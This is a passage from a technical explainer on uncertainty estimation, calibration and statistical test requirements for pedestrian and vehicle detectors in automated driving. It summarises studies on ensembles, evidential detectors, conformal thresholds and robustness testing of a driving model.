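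With no evidence either way, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 49 units of evidence on each side, the probability is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is only 0.02. The network can therefore distinguish an object it has little basis for classifying from one that looks equally like two things. For each edge of the bounding box, it similarly divides the possible positions into 16 bins and computes evidence for each bin.

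The size of the uncertainty is partly a design choice. Training rewards evidence for the right answer and penalises evidence for wrong ones, and the strength of that penalty affects how much evidence the network produces. A unit of evidence therefore does not correspond to a number of training images. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues had to limit the penalty for box edges to a tenth of its full weight because training otherwise collapsed.

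For positions, a network can also learn a variance, which expresses how far its estimate is likely to be from the truth. If the estimated position is x̂, the labelled position is x₀ and the predicted variance is σ², the loss is

½[(x̂ − x₀)²/σ² + ln σ²].

The first term penalises large errors that come with a small variance, and the second penalises needlessly large variances. Suppose the estimate is typically off by 0.5 metres. A predicted standard deviation of 0.1 metres gives a loss of about 10.2, one of 2 metres gives 0.7, and the correct 0.5 metres gives −0.2, the lowest possible. The network learns to match its predicted standard deviation to its typical error on training images, so the two may not match on new kinds of image.

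A feature-density method measures how closely the network's internal description of an object matches its descriptions of training objects. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) use a detector with 900 internal "queries", each of which can describe one object. They run the trained detector on its training images and save the 256 numbers that describe each correctly detected object. A second model then learns which combinations of these numbers are common for each class. In operation, this model computes the density at each new query, which measures how common its combination of numbers is. A low density means the training set contained few similar objects.

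Like a novelty detector, this method measures how familiar an input is, not whether the network's output is correct. It also works only if the network's features separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. If a person in an unfamiliar, bulky costume produces almost the same features as a bush, the density will be high.

The table compares the cost of each method with that of one ordinary network.

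| Method | Training | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | About twice as much | One pass for each set of weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The same | One pass for each set of units |
| Deep ensemble | One full training run per member | One pass per member |
| Evidential outputs | About the same | One pass |
| Learned variances | About the same | One pass |
| Feature density | The same, plus fitting the density model | One pass, plus the density calculation |

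Running extra passes one after another delays the result while the car keeps moving. At 70 km/h, the top speed in SMIRK's ODD, a car travels about 0.6 metres during a pass of 30 milliseconds, an invented but plausible figure. During six such passes, the car travels 3.5 metres. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but needs more hardware. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured an extra 9 milliseconds for their preferred density model on a data-centre processor, and 0.6 milliseconds for a simpler one that performed almost as well.

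### Dividing the uncertainty in bits

With several predictions for the same image, the car can use the entropy formula introduced earlier to split the total uncertainty into the members' average entropy and their disagreement. If the probability that a pedestrian is present is p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If three members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The members' entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65. The remaining 0.35 bits come from disagreement among the members. The table compares this with two other sets of predictions.

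| Probabilities of a pedestrian | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The total uncertainty is the same in the first two rows, but the members differ only in the first. If the object in the last row is a signpost, all three members are wrong, yet the total uncertainty is low and the disagreement is zero. The calculation uses only the members' predictions, so it cannot detect an error they all share.

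Disagreement can also be small when members prefer different answers. Suppose one member gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for pedestrian, cyclist and car, another gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a third gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Each favours a different class, but disagreement accounts for only 0.10 of the 1.58 bits of total uncertainty because none is confident.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe alternatives that compare the members pair by pair. One, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, responds more strongly to such differences, but it has no upper limit, so a single member that gives a class almost zero probability can dominate the result. A related measure, based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, stays between 0 and 1 bit but is less sensitive. None of these alternatives can detect an error that every member makes with the same probabilities.

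### What disagreement leaves out

Disagreement among the networks in a deep ensemble mostly reflects the random seeds used in training. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) compared this disagreement with the effect of collecting a different sample of data. To separate variation due to the data from variation due to the seeds, they imitated new samples by randomly reweighting the training examples and trained a separate ensemble on each version.

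On the small images of CIFAR-10, the variation due to the data averaged only 11% of the variation due to the seeds. The figure was 30% for ImageNet, 37% for a collection of news articles, and 66% for a set of skin lesion photographs, which had only 900 training images. An ordinary ensemble, whose members all train on the same data, closely matched the variation due to the seeds but did not capture the variation due to the data.

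Jain and Bates suggest that developers who want to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. The experiment supports this only for more data of the same kind. The method changes the importance of SMIRK's existing training images, none of which shows a child, so it could not measure what images of children would add.

Jain and Bates analyze mathematically when more data would help. For two classes and a large training set, the disagreement in nats is approximately v/[2p(1 − p)], where v is the variance of the predicted probability and p is the true probability. If v is 0.01, the disagreement is 0.02 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.95. The same variance produces more disagreement when the right answer is nearly certain, because more data could then determine the answer. The variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so doubling the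 number of examples halves the disagreement. The derivation assumes that the network's design can represent the true probabilities exactly and that the data can identify the right weights. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

Errors that an ensemble's members share can even look like noise in the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, show this with an artificial task with a known true answer. In one region, the data has almost no noise but follows a curve that is hard to learn. The members get the curve wrong in similar ways, so their disagreement stays low, while their learned variances rise to cover the errors. A reader of the two estimates would conclude that the data is noisy and that more data would not help, when the real problem is a poor fit.

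In the earlier example of estimating a pedestrian's distance from the height of a bounding box, a network with the straight line's bias would learn a variance of about 8 square metres. All of it would be classed as noise, although half comes from the bias. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that no estimate of this kind can be complete, because measuring bias requires the true answer. They accept such estimates in safety-critical systems only if users fully understand these limits.

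An ensemble is also a trained model with fixed weights. Engineers cannot know how much its members will disagree on an untested image, so an uncertainty estimate gives them another output to test.

### Calibration error for detectors

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct outputs. To measure how far a detector falls short of this, Beemelmanns and colleagues use the detection expected calibration error. They sort detections into 25 bins by confidence and calculate

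D-ECE = Σ w_b |s_b − π_b|,

where w_b is the share of all detections in bin b, s_b is their average confidence, and π_b is the share that are correct.

For example, suppose that 600 detections have an average confidence of 0.3 and 25% are correct, and another 400 have an average confidence of 0.8 and 60% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

A detector can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores do not help distinguish correct detections from false ones. If half of all detections are correct and every one has a confidence of 0.5, the calibration error is zero, but the scores cannot separate a pedestrian from a false alarm. The measure also covers only the objects that the detector reports, so a pedestrian it misses does not affect the result.

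Developers can often correct confidence scores after training without changing what the network has learned. With isotonic regression, they use labelled images to fit a rising step function that maps the original confidence to the observed share of correct detections. If detections with a score of 0.8 were correct only 60% of the time, the function replaces 0.8 with 0.6. Temperature scaling is a simpler method that divides the network's raw scores by a constant.

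Conformal prediction also uses labelled calibration data, but produces a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". Developers can choose the method's settings so that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, provided that the calibration images and those in operation are statistically interchangeable. Distribution shift breaks this condition. The guarantee is also an average, so it would still hold if the sets contained the right answer for 92% of adults and only 52% of children, as long as children made up 5% of the people.

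### Camera and lidar detectors under changed conditions

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested whether such corrections still work when conditions change. They used nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore with ten object classes. They tested two detectors, one using images from six cameras and the other using lidar data. After training, they fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation set and tested them on the other 60%.

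The changed conditions came from MultiCorrupt, a benchmark with ten kinds of artificial damage at three levels of severity. The detailed results cover snow, fog and motion blur for both camera and lidar. They also cover excessive brightness and darkness for the camera, and missing beams, missing points and misalignment for lidar.

The team also developed a density-aware correction. For isotonic regression, it combines the original confidence and the feature density into one number, then fits the step function to that number. A detection of an unfamiliar-looking object can therefore get a lower corrected confidence than a detection of a familiar-looking object with the same original confidence.

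The table gives calibration errors averaged over the ten classes and twelve confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. Both isotonic corrections use a separate function for each class.

| Method | Camera, familiar | Camera, damaged | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Dropout, six passes | 9.5% | Not reported | 16.5% | Not reported |
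| Ensemble of six | 9.1% | Not reported | 16.0% | Not reported |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Density-aware isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Calibrating each class separately clearly helped, even on damaged data. A single isotonic function for all classes reduced the camera model's error under damage only to 12.0%. But the class-wise corrections became much less accurate when conditions changed, and the camera model's error more than doubled. Adding the density made little difference on average.

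That small average gain for the camera model came from darkness, where the density-aware version reduced the error from 8.4% to 6.5%. It also helped slightly with snow and brightness, but did worse than plain isotonic regression in fog and motion blur. Across the four conditions other than darkness, its error averaged 7.4%, compared with 7.2% for the plain version. For the lidar model, it helped most with missing beams and misalignment, but made calibration worse in snow, fog and motion blur. A developer therefore cannot assume that using density will improve calibration under a new kind of change.

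The results were better when the city changed. The team trained and calibrated the camera model on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore. Without correction, the calibration error was 10.1%. Isotonic regression reduced it to 5.1%, and the density-aware version to 3.6%.

The team tested the estimates of position separately. If a detector gives a range that should contain the true position 90% of the time, one can count how often it does. The miscalibration area is the average gap between the stated and observed percentages, over all stated levels from 0 to 100%. It can reach 50% if the ranges are far too narrow.

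On familiar camera data, the learned variances had a miscalibration area of 4.4% before correction and 1.7% after class-wise temperature scaling. The density-aware version reached 1.5%. The miscalibration area was 28.9% for the spread of the ensemble's boxes and 35.9% for that of the dropout boxes. Both spreads greatly understated the boxes' actual errors.

Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried a rule that calculates the variance for each class from the object's distance alone. Its miscalibration area was 2.4% on familiar data, better than that of the uncorrected learned variances, but rose to 7.4% on damaged images. With temperature scaling, the learned variances reached 3.8% on those images, and the density-aware version reached 3.5%. An estimate can therefore do well on familiar data without responding to the condition of the image.

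### Why ensembles and evidential detectors do well elsewhere

In their 2020 survey, Arnez and colleagues called deep ensembles a gold standard for many driving tasks. They cited studies in which ensembles were better calibrated than dropout when labelling every pixel of a street image or estimating depth. For recognising traffic signs, ensembles performed best, with dropout a close second.

In sign classification and depth estimation, the outputs of an ensemble's members are easy to compare. Every network gives a class for the same sign or a distance for the same pixel, so the software only has to average matching outputs. Object detectors each produce their own list of boxes, and these lists may differ in length and order, so the software has to decide which boxes refer to the same object before averaging them.

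Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the poor results of their ensemble to this step. They grouped nearby boxes of the same class, but nuScenes contains many traffic cones and barriers that stand close together, so the software often merged boxes around separate objects. For the camera model, this lowered the mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, from 38.3 to 33.2. With one way of grouping the boxes, going from six to twelve ensemble members reduced the score from 27.5 to 23.5. Earlier work on the same kind of grouping had used KITTI, a driving data set with fewer classes and less crowded scenes.

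The comparison with the corrected models is also uneven, because the team reports no results for the ensemble with isotonic regression. The uncorrected ensemble was no better calibrated than a single uncorrected network, but the results do not show how well calibrated it could have been after correction.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes ensembles of four lidar networks that merge their boxes and report a car only if at least three networks detect it. If one network misses the car, the disagreement score rises to at least 0.25. But if only two detect it, the ensemble reports nothing and so gives no uncertainty estimate, even though the networks are evenly split.

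*GroupEnsemble* (2026) tests an ensemble method for the same broad family of detectors that Beemelmanns and colleagues studied. On three data sets, a hybrid of this method and dropout does better than deep ensembles on some measures and needs much less computation. Sampling several predictions can therefore work for such detectors, but success depends on how the design produces and combines them.

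Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues avoid merging because their evidential detector makes only one pass. They trained it and an ordinary YOLOv8 on KITTI, then tested both on KITTI, nuScenes, and MUSES, a data set with severe weather. They included only cars and pedestrians.

Here, AUROC measures how well the uncertainty about a box's position separates correct from incorrect detections. It is the probability that an incorrect detection has a higher uncertainty than a correct one, so guessing gives 50%. The table compares the two detectors, with uncertainty calculated as entropy for both.

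| Test data | Mean average precision: ordinary / evidential | AUROC: ordinary / evidential |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 91.0 / 86.3 | 79.1% / 94.4% |
| MUSES | 6.1 / 6.7 | 82.8% / 98.2% |
| nuScenes | 17.8 / 17.3 | 88.5% / 97.9% |

On all three data sets, the evidential detector's uncertainty was much better at identifying bad boxes than the other detector's. Using the amount of evidence instead of entropy gave slightly lower figures, between 93.1% and 95.3%. The benefit therefore seems to come from how the network was trained rather than from the special formula for uncertainty. Both detectors used the same single random seed, so the advantage could be larger or smaller in another training run.

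A detector can perform very poorly even when its uncertainty estimates have a high AUROC, because the AUROC covers only the boxes the detector produces and leaves out the objects it misses. On MUSES, both detectors performed too badly to support safe driving, however well the uncertainty ranked their boxes.

The evidential detector also had much lower calibration errors for its class scores: 0.5% on KITTI, 0.1% on MUSES and 0.2% on nuScenes, compared with 3.4%, 15.4% and 18.8% for the ordinary detector. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues warn that they did not recalibrate the ordinary detector and that the evidential one tends to be underconfident, which can lower the measured error. For example, if only ten of 1,000 boxes are correct and every box has a confidence of 0.01, the calibration error is zero, even though the detector is almost useless.

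These results are compatible with those of Beemelmanns and colleagues, because ranking and calibration are different properties. If every correct detection has a confidence of 0.99 and every incorrect one has 0.95, the ranking is perfect, but the confidence of the incorrect detections is far too high. Selecting doubtful images for review requires a good ranking. Weighing the probability of a pedestrian against the disadvantages of braking, as a planner might, also requires calibrated scores.

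### Does low confidence reveal a weakness in the model?

Czarnecki and Salay propose treating low-confidence pedestrian detections as signs of a weakness in the model. This works best when the training data did not determine the answer and the uncertainty estimate responds to that gap in the data. For example, the disagreement between detectors A and B about the person in the road points to the missing training image. The density-aware results for darkness suggest that some estimates can respond to similar gaps in real detectors.

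Low confidence can also be correct. Suppose a distant shape at dusk could be a pedestrian or a post, and such shapes turn out to be pedestrians half the time. If three ensemble members each give a probability of 0.5, their estimates match the actual frequency. Training on more images of the same kind would not change this estimate, and training the network to be more confident would make it less well calibrated. Radar or a closer view might show which object it is.

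Zero disagreement is not enough to identify such a case, because a shared bias can look like noise. Developers could instead check whether people recognise a pedestrian in the same image, as with the half-hidden child. If people do, the low confidence revealed a weakness.

The proposal gives no warning when the network is confidently wrong, for example because all the members of an ensemble have learned the same shortcut, like the ink marks in the skin cancer photographs. Confident errors remain even when calibration is perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perfectly calibrated detector reports 10,000 pedestrians, 9,000 with a confidence of 0.99 and 1,000 with a confidence of 0.6. Then 90 of the high-confidence detections and 400 of the low-confidence ones are false. Reviewing the low-confidence group would uncover the 400 errors, but the other 600 detections reviewed would be correct,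 and the review would miss the 90 high-confidence errors.

The proposal also requires a detection. If the network produces no box for a pedestrian, or the software discards the box because its score is below the threshold, developers have no low-confidence detection to investigate. They can look for such misses by having people label recorded images, including those in which the network reported nothing, or by comparing the camera's detections with another sensor's.

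## Whether test results hold under new conditions

Labeling recorded drives and counting what a network missed gives developers a miss rate for the roads, weather and light in those recordings. They still need a reason to expect a similar rate in other places and weather. Statistics can provide one, but only under assumptions that often don't hold on public roads.

### The safety contract

Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe the task of assuring a trained network as showing that it fulfils a safety contract. For every input that meets certain assumptions, the network's output must meet a guarantee. In symbols,

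∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here I is the set of possible inputs, A(i) means that input i meets the assumptions, M(i) is the network's output, and G(i, M(i)) means that the output meets the guarantee. For SMIRK, the assumptions could be clear daylight and one upright pedestrian on a country road, and the guarantee could be that the network locates the pedestrian to within 50 cm. These assumptions exclude fog, so no output for an image taken in fog can break the contract.

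No realistic perception network meets its guarantee on every allowed input, so Burton and Herd ask only that it succeed often enough, counting each input by how likely it is to occur. The same two researchers state this condition in a later paper. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, write it as

[Σ p(i) over inputs that meet A and G] / [Σ p(i) over inputs that meet A] ≥ AC,

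where p(i) is the probability of input i within the ODD and AC is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest success rate that keeps the risk acceptable.

Nobody can add up all possible inputs, and developers often cannot observe the guarantee itself, such as the absence of a hazardous action. They therefore choose a property Q that they can measure, such as whether the predicted box matches the label, and count successes in a finite sample:

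[number of samples that meet A and Q] / [number of samples that meet A].

The estimated failure rate is one minus this share. Burton and Herd call the difference between it and the actual failure rate in operation the "assurance gap". In the earlier invented example of a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, the failure rate was 2.8% on the test set and 6% on the road, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. With a real detector, engineers know only the test-set figure.

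### What the estimate takes for granted

The simple count gives every item in the sample the same weight, so it is accurate only if the sample has the same mix of situations as the road. Good coverage requires developers to deliberately collect rare scenes, which moves the sample away from that mix. The mix on the road also changes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives new roads and roadworks as examples, and treats estimating the mix as an open problem.

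The usual confidence calculations also require independent samples. Ten images of the same pedestrian within one second are closer to one test than to ten. Failures on the road can also cluster. For example, all the cars in a fleet run the same weights and meet the first snow of winter within hours of each other.

The measured property has to serve as a proxy for the guarantee, but the two can differ. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, gives equal weight to missing a person ten metres ahead and missing one on a distant pavement. This mismatch can also make a detector look worse than it is, as with the two SMIRK boxes that failed the overlap test although braking would have been right.

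The assumptions A must remain true while the car drives. Clear daylight fades gradually, and a car may not detect when it leaves the conditions of its contract. Burton and Herd add that assumptions can become invalid over the years as the surroundings change or experience reveals new triggering conditions, which are specific conditions of a driving scenario that set off a hazardous reaction.

Finally, M has to be the network that developers tested. Retraining replaces it, and fitting it into a car's computer also changes it, though less. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, described storing weights with fewer digits, removing some weights, or training a smaller network to imitate the larger one, and then repeating the simulation tests. Even so, the study concludes that results from development do not always transfer reliably to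 the vehicle.

Even when all of this holds, a finite sample leaves some doubt. Herd and Burton trained a network that recognised 470 of 480 test images of construction signs, a recall of 98%. Sample size alone gives a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1%. Allowing for imperfect calibration widens the interval to 94% to 99.4%. They advise safety engineers to assume a recall of at most 94%. If the test images covered only 90% of the listed combinations of conditions, the lower end would drop to 70%.

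These discounts come from a chosen rule for combining degrees of trust. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to check how well the rule reflects actual statistical uncertainty. The 94% is better understood as a cautious planning figure than as an estimate of recall, because poor calibration does not change how many signs the network found.

### Guarantees from labelled data

Some statistical methods are designed to bound a network's risk without assuming anything about how good the network is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the average of a loss that is high when an output is bad. Conformal prediction covers the case in which the loss is 1 if the set of possible answers leaves out the right one and 0 otherwise.

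Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that a developer has only one such set. With many calibration examples, about half of the developers who aim for 95% coverage end up slightly below it. A safety engineer would rather have a guarantee for the particular system that will be deployed. *Learn then Test* (2021) provides one by choosing a setting, such as a threshold, so that the risk stays below a limit α with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If α is 1% and δ is 5%, at most one developer in twenty would choose a threshold whose risk exceeds 1%.

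This guarantee, like that of conformal prediction, no longer holds after a distribution shift. Patel and Jung examined how such a shift affects a threshold.

### A threshold in rain and at a distance

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung used the two four-network lidar ensembles described earlier, one trained on KITTI and the other on nuScenes, and considered only cars. The software rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the planner. They tested spatial uncertainty, which rises as the networks' boxes overlap less, separately from existence uncertainty, which rises as the networks' average confidence falls.

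Their performance target, a limit on how often a component may err, concerns false detections. For each frame (one lidar point cloud), they calculated the share of accepted detections that were wrong, then averaged these shares over all frames. The average had to stay below α. Before computing any results, they chose target values for α of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and looser values of 5% and 10% for exploration.

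To choose a threshold with *Learn then Test*, they started with the lowest candidate, which accepts almost nothing, and checked whether the labelled frames ruled out an average error share above α. They moved up through the candidates until one failed, and kept the last one that passed. Then they applied this threshold, unchanged, to frames from another condition. They tested both directions between near and far distance on each data set, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two data sets.

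The target's status in the new condition depends on the 95% confidence interval for the error share there. The target is "applicable" if the whole interval lies at or below α, "not applicable" if it lies entirely above α, and "not determined" if α falls inside it. If even the lowest candidate threshold fails in the original condition, there is no threshold to transfer.

No threshold passed at the 0.1% or 0.01% limit. The other three limits, combined with eight transfers, two uncertainty estimates and five random divisions of the data, give 240 outcomes. When Patel and Jung counted every frame as an independent test, 168 of these were conclusive. At the 1% limit, the target was inapplicable in all five divisions only for the transfer of the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. It was inapplicable in some divisions for two of the distance transfers, and in none for weather. At the 10%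 limit, transfers into far distance and into rain failed to meet the target in at least four of five divisions for at least one uncertainty estimate. Transfers in the opposite directions always met it.

Transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Most of this loss comes from the strictness of the limit rather than from the transfer, because thresholds chosen in the new condition itself kept a median of at most 33%. A frame in which the software accepts nothing counts as free of errors, so a threshold can meet the limit by rejecting nearly every car, as happened in one transfer from KITTI to nuScenes. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target that limits missed objects.

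Besides the cars whose detections were rejected, there were cars that the ensemble never found. The nuScenes networks had completed only about half of the usual training, and their correct detections covered about 40% of all labelled cars before any threshold was applied. If that share held in each condition, keeping 29% of those detections would leave the planner with roughly 12% of the labelled cars.

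### Why the separation score missed the change in rain

The separation score is the AUROC, as in the tests of the evidential detector. The table shows how this score and the share of wrong detections changed in four transfers that exceeded the 10% limit when frames were treated as independent. The shares include detections that the threshold would reject.

| Transfer | Uncertainty estimate | AUROC | Wrong detections |
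|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

The AUROC fell as distance increased, which would have alerted developers to a problem. In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, even though the average share of errors among accepted detections increased from 9% to 17%.

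AUROC compares one wrong detection with one correct one, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones (both rates are invented). Out of 100 detections in clear weather, 67 are correct and 33 wrong, so the threshold accepts about 60 correct and 7 wrong ones, and about 10% of accepted detections are wrong. In rain, 58 are correct and 42 wrong. The same threshold then accepts about 52 correct and 8 wrong ones, and the percentage of accepted detections that are wrong rises to about 14%, although the uncertainty estimate separates correct from wrong detections just as well.

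The rest of the increase in the average error share in rainy scenes came from which frames the errors occurred in. Each frame has equal weight in the average, and a single falsely detected car in an otherwise empty frame gives that frame an error share of 100%. The rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so Patel and Jung do not conclude that rain caused the increase.

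The transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed for another reason. The spatial estimate took lower values on KITTI, so the same threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections there, compared with 8% on nuScenes. Better separation did not help because the threshold was too high for KITTI. This transfer changes both the data set and the trained detector, so it is a comparison, not evidence about any one road condition.

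### How many independent scenes a test needs

All these results treat frames as independent, but they are not. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, and its labelled frames are half a second apart, so one parked car can appear in dozens of them. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence as one test, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were conclusive. All five were on nuScenes, at the exploratory 10% limit, and found the target applicable, so no transfer failed the test. The frame-by-frame failures are therefore good reasons to investigate distance and rain, but the data does not prove them at the stated error probability.

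A short calculation shows why there was so little to conclude. If the true error rate is just above α, the probability that n independent tests all turn out free of errors is close to (1 − α)ⁿ. To rule out such a rate with an error probability of at most δ, developers need (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

This is the zero-failure bound. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it is 2.996/0.01005, or 298.1, so developers need 299 tests. Patel and Jung use δ = 0.05 to choose a threshold and δ = 0.025 to test it, because the true value can lie above or below their interval.

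| Limit α | Tests needed to choose a threshold (δ = 0.05) | Tests needed to check it (δ = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

Dividing the nuScenes validation set by scene gives 68 scenes for choosing a threshold and 67 for testing it, with 9 to 12 rainy scenes in each part. KITTI gives 20 drives for choosing the threshold and 21 for testing it. Even if all 67 nuScenes test scenes were free of errors, they could only show that the error rate is below 5.4%, and ten error-free rainy scenes could only show that the error rate in rain is below 31%.

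These numbers are minimums. If each scene either passes or fails, a single failure raises the requirement at the 1% limit from 299 scenes to 473. The minimums apply only to showing that a detector is good enough, since a few scenes full of errors can be enough to show that it is not.

The developers need scenes from hundreds of separate occasions. Although 368 scenes of 20 seconds add up to only about two hours of driving, two hours in one rainstorm would not be enough, because the scenes would share the same rain, streets and traffic. Stricter limits require an unrealistic number of tests. Showing that a system meets Czarnecki's example requirement, at most a one-in-a-billion probability of missing a nearby pedestrian, would take about three billion independent encounters without a miss.

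### Driving models without a separate perception component

A vision-language-action model is a single network that turns camera images into a planned path and usually also explains the plan in words. It need not list the objects it detects, so developers have no boxes to compare with labels and have to test the path instead. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested the paths planned by Alpamayo R1, a driving model with ten billion weights. They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips, first in their original form and then with each of eight disturbances: four levels of random pixel noise, a darker image, a brighter image and two densities of artificial fog. This gave 15,968 disturbed runs.

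A noise level counted as safe if the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one grew by less than 15%. The highest safe noise level across all clips was 50. When the clips were separated by manoeuvre, it was also 50 for lane keeping and for following a vehicle. For passing, right turns, stop signals and intersections it was 70, the highest level tested. It was 30 for moving slightly to the right around an obstacle, but there were only seven such clips.

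The differences between manoeuvres are less certain than they appear from these figures. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled the clips, stop signals reached the limit of 70 in only 56% of the samples and intersections in 58%. The 15% rule is also more lenient where the model was already less accurate. Without any disturbance, the model's path was off by 2.47 metres at stop signals, so the rule allowed another 37 cm, compared with 20 cm in lane keeping, where the path was off by 1.31 metres.

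Priyadershi and Frtunikj's second measurement was how much the plan changed. In 34% of the disturbed runs, the model's explanation changed, and in those runs the path moved about five times as far from the undisturbed one as in the others. They grouped these runs into six bands by the size of the change. Although the model seemed to tolerate more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, 11.8% of the runs at stop signals fell into the two highest bands, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. They conclude that developers should report both measurements for each kind of scenario.

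The study suggests that this pattern arises because failures at stop signals and intersections are rare but large, since a disturbed model either stops or drives on. Its counts support the claim that the changes are large, but not that they are rare. The model's explanation changed in 36% of the disturbed runs at intersections, compared with 26% in lane keeping. The study did not record collisions or broken traffic rules, so it does not show whether the large changes were dangerous.

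The safety contract for such a model has to state its guarantee in terms of the path, so a failed test does not show whether the model failed to detect a red light or detected it and planned badly. Manufacturers that buy the model from a supplier may also be unable to retrain it or use its weights to compute an ensemble's disagreement, which makes tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs even more important.

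### Reweighting the test data

If developers know how the mix of situations on the road differs from the mix in their tests, they can correct for it without new recordings. They multiply each result by

w(x) = p_road(x) / p_test(x),

the ratio of how common input x is in the two places. In the day-and-night example, nine in ten tested pedestrians appeared by day, but only half of those on the road did. Each daytime result gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night-time result a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted miss rate is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 10%, which comes to the correct 6%.

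*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) uses the same weights to restore the guarantee of conformal prediction, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends their use to other kinds of risk. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the right answer for a given input stays the same. This assumption is often reasonable for images, since a picture of a pedestrian shows a pedestrian in any city.

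The other requirements are harder to meet. The method, as presented in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), requires knowing the ratio. Nobody knows how likely a particular camera image is, so in practice engineers would have to weight by listed features such as darkness or rain, and assume that the night-time images in the test set resemble nights on the road. The method also requires overlap, which *KMM-CP* (2026) formally states as the condition that anything that can occur in operation must also be able to occur in the calibration data. SMIRK's training images leave out children, and if the test images do too, weighting cannot correct for the omission.

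Large weights also reduce how much information the test data provide. In the day-and-night example, the average squared weight is 2.8, so 1,000 tested pedestrians provide about as much information as 360 would without weighting. Pournaderi proves that no rule for choosing a threshold can avoid a loss of this kind in general.

Pournaderi's example has a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data but 1% of the cases in operation. Its members get a weight of 21, which under older bounds has the same effect as making the whole calibration set 21 times smaller. The new bound reduces this factor to 5.2 when the permitted error rate is 5%. This is possible because the subgroup's share of cases is smaller than the permitted error rate. A system could therefore satisfy the guarantee while failing for the whole subgroup, like the earlier detector that missed everyone in a wheelchair.

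### Testing each condition

Developers can avoid reweighting by requiring the network to meet its target separately in every condition. Patel and Jung point out that a threshold that meets a limit in both clear weather and rain also meets it for any mixture of the two, so developers don't have to predict how often it will rain. This works only if the conditions don't overlap and each one looks the same in operation as in the recordings.

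Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that an overall figure can hide differences between conditions. They divided validation images from the BDD100K driving data set by weather and time of day, and counted how many people a YOLOv12 detector found in each group.

| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
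| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

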